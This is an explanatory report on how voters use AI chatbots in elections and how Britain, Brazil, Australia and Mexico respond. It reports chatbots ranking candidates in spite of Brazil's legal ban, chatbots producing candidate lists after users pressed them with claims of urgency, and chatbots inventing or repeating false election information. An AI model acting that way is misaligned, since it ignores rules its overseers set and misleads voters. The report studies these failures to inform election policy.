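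The best evidence on how many British voters rely on these answers is *AI, elections and online misinformation* (2026), a survey by the polling company Opinium with Demos. It covered 2,005 UK adults, surveyed online between 30 April and 6 May 2026, with results weighted to match the population. One in five respondents had used an AI chatbot or AI search to find information about the 7 May elections. Almost half (49 per cent) did not trust chatbots for this purpose, and the same share did not trust social media.

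The true share of users may be somewhat lower, because an online survey misses people who are rarely online. Robinson compares the figure with about 13 per cent in 2024. Election Analysis' *From chatbots to the ballotbox* (2026) cites a study in which 13 per cent of eligible voters had used conversational AI to inform their vote. If that is the same figure, some of the rise comes from also counting AI search.

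Cooke reports that 30 per cent of Opinium's respondents said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated clip or image of a candidate or politician in the month before the elections. Demos extrapolated this to 16.5 million adults. Another 39 per cent were unsure whether they had seen one. More respondents doubted that they could spot a deepfake (43 per cent) than felt confident that they could (38 per cent).

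Such polls miss the fakes that fooled people and count genuine clips that people wrongly suspected. Suppose 10 per cent of voters saw a deepfake and half of them recognised it. If 28 per cent of the other voters mistook something genuine for a fake, the poll would show about 30 per cent. It would show the same if 60 per cent saw a deepfake, half of them recognised it and nobody mistook anything genuine for a fake.

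The question also covered far more than election deception. The most common subject was Donald Trump, named by 45 per cent, presumably of those who had seen a deepfake. Many of those clips were probably jokes, and Trump was not standing for election in Britain. Full Fact's *The Elections Bill* cites an earlier survey by the regulator Ofcom that found similar uncertainty, with 46 per cent not sure whether they had seen a deepfake. The answers about chatbots are more reliable, because people usually know whether they have typed a question into one.

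### Brazil's ban on recommendations

Brazil's TSE added a rule for chatbots to its 2026 campaign resolution. AI systems may not rank, recommend or prioritise candidates, campaigns, parties or coalitions. They also may not express opinions, indicate an electoral preference or otherwise favour or disfavour anyone in the race. The ban applies even when a user asks for a recommendation, according to AFP's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026).

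Weeks after the court set the rule, AFP asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini for the best candidates in the 2026 elections, and all three ranked some. ChatGPT named Tarcísio de Freitas, the governor of São Paulo, and Romeu Zema as the "technically" best options.

The Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) tested chatbots for *Boca de IA* in March, before the rule took effect. It repeated the tests in May and found that the chatbots ranked candidates more often. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-written summary, reports that in August the campaign group Ekō found Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok still recommending candidates and giving false information.

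The court has mostly indirect means of enforcement. TSE's *Portaria nº 463* (2026), an order of 27 July, regulates the compliance plans that companies must submit. The public version of OpenAI's plan, *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), is dated 16 August and centres on ChatGPT. The plan gives the court a written promise to hold the company to, but it came five months after the rule and less than two months before the vote.

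In Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice* (2026), electoral lawyer Fernando Neisser said the court had built up agreements with social media companies since 2018 but had no such relationship with OpenAI. A resolution also cannot create a new penalty. João Victor Archegas, a researcher at the Rio institute, doubted that companies could easily make a separate version of a model for one country's election period.

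American experience suggests that a chatbot's first refusal to recommend candidates is weak evidence that it will keep refusing. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (McQue, 2026) describes a test for NPR in which five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates in New York. Bot Mutiny reports that four of them produced lists within two or three prompts, usually after the user claimed to be in a hurry. IFPG's researchers call these "leaky refusals". OpenAI replied that the test was designed to elicit such answers and did not represent normal use. Anthropic said that requests about whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01 per cent of Claude's American conversations in one week of September.

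Poor advice from chatbots is still a reason for some kind of rule. Liberties, a European civil liberties group, tested chatbots before Hungary's 2026 election and found that they rarely mentioned Tisza, one of the main parties, even for a voter whose beliefs matched the party's. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority found that four chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than half of cases.

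It is much less clear whether such advice changes votes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded from its own research that concerns about chatbots' effect on politics may be "somewhat exaggerated", though it studied only one election and short sessions.

Brazil's rule, as worded, could also prohibit useful answers. If a voter asks which candidates want to raise the minimum wage, any reply would name some candidates and not others, so a cautious company might prefer to refuse. The prohibitions on ranking and favouring candidates would not apply to a chatbot that gave the wrong polling date.

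### Official text in Australia and preset answers in Mexico

Australia's electoral commission is trying to improve what chatbots find. International IDEA reports that the commission now gives less priority to conventional search rankings and more to "generative engine optimization", arranging text so that AI tools pick it up. The commission is also moving videos from hosting sites back to its own website and using file structures that AI search tools recognise better.

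The commission may add assistants to its website, and is exploring several specialised models for subjects such as enrolment, postal voting and political donations instead of one general chatbot. Staff would still answer complex questions by phone and email.

Mexico's National Electoral Institute (INE) has been more cautious. It is limiting its assistant, INÉS, to preset answers until it has solved the problem of chatbots making up answers, which is worst in languages with little training text.

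The American results support that caution. De la Fuente and colleagues found that the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71 per cent in English to 55 per cent in Spanish, even though Spanish is one of the world's most widely spoken languages. The gap would be different in Mexico, where official texts are in Spanish, but answers in a language with almost no official text online are likely to be worse. INE could start on Mexico's indigenous languages without a language model. Having people translate fifty preset answers into ten of them would produce 500 short texts to check.

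### Banning, supplying or running

Commissions can restrict what chatbots say, give companies better information or run a chatbot themselves.

| Approach | Example | What it can improve | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban certain answers | Brazil | Biased advice on whom to vote for | Companies ignore the ban, or refuse useful questions to be safe |
| Supply official data | Australia's website | Dates, deadlines and voting rules | The chatbot uses a worse source or misreads the official one |
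| Run an official chatbot | Mexico's INÉS | Answers that the commission can test and correct | Mistakes carry official authority, or few voters use it |

Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* (2024) found that Gemini was already often declining to answer questions about that year's British general election. A refusal does little harm if it sends the voter to the right office. ChatGPT mentioned an official state website in 88.2 per cent of its answers when States United asked where to vote, but in only 33.6 per cent of its answers to other questions. A rule requiring chatbots to link to an official website in every answer about voting would be easier to check than a ban on "prioritising" a candidate.

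Supplying data to AI companies is the cheapest option and does not need a new law. In the United States, the non-profit Democracy Works offers them a constantly updated data feed and a 40-page manual, *Integrating Election Data into Generative AI Tools*. OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced partnerships with it, but the Post found significant errors in their voter guides. A small website, whose owner described himself to the paper as "just a guy with a laptop," listed the wrong district for a county in Georgia, and ChatGPT repeated the error.

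Bot Mutiny reports that campaigns and influence operations now also write material for chatbots to repeat, using the same methods as Australia's commission. The commission has official authority, but it can't make chatbot companies favor its pages over competing material.

An official chatbot would let a commission control both the text and the corrections. It could use a language model only to work out what the voter is asking, then show an answer that staff have written and checked. The model might still pick the wrong answer. If staff tried 500 realistic questions and found no mistakes, the true error rate would probably be below 0.6 per cent, or up to 6,000 mistakes in a million questions. But each mistake would be a correct answer to a different question, so a voter would have a fair chance of noticing it.
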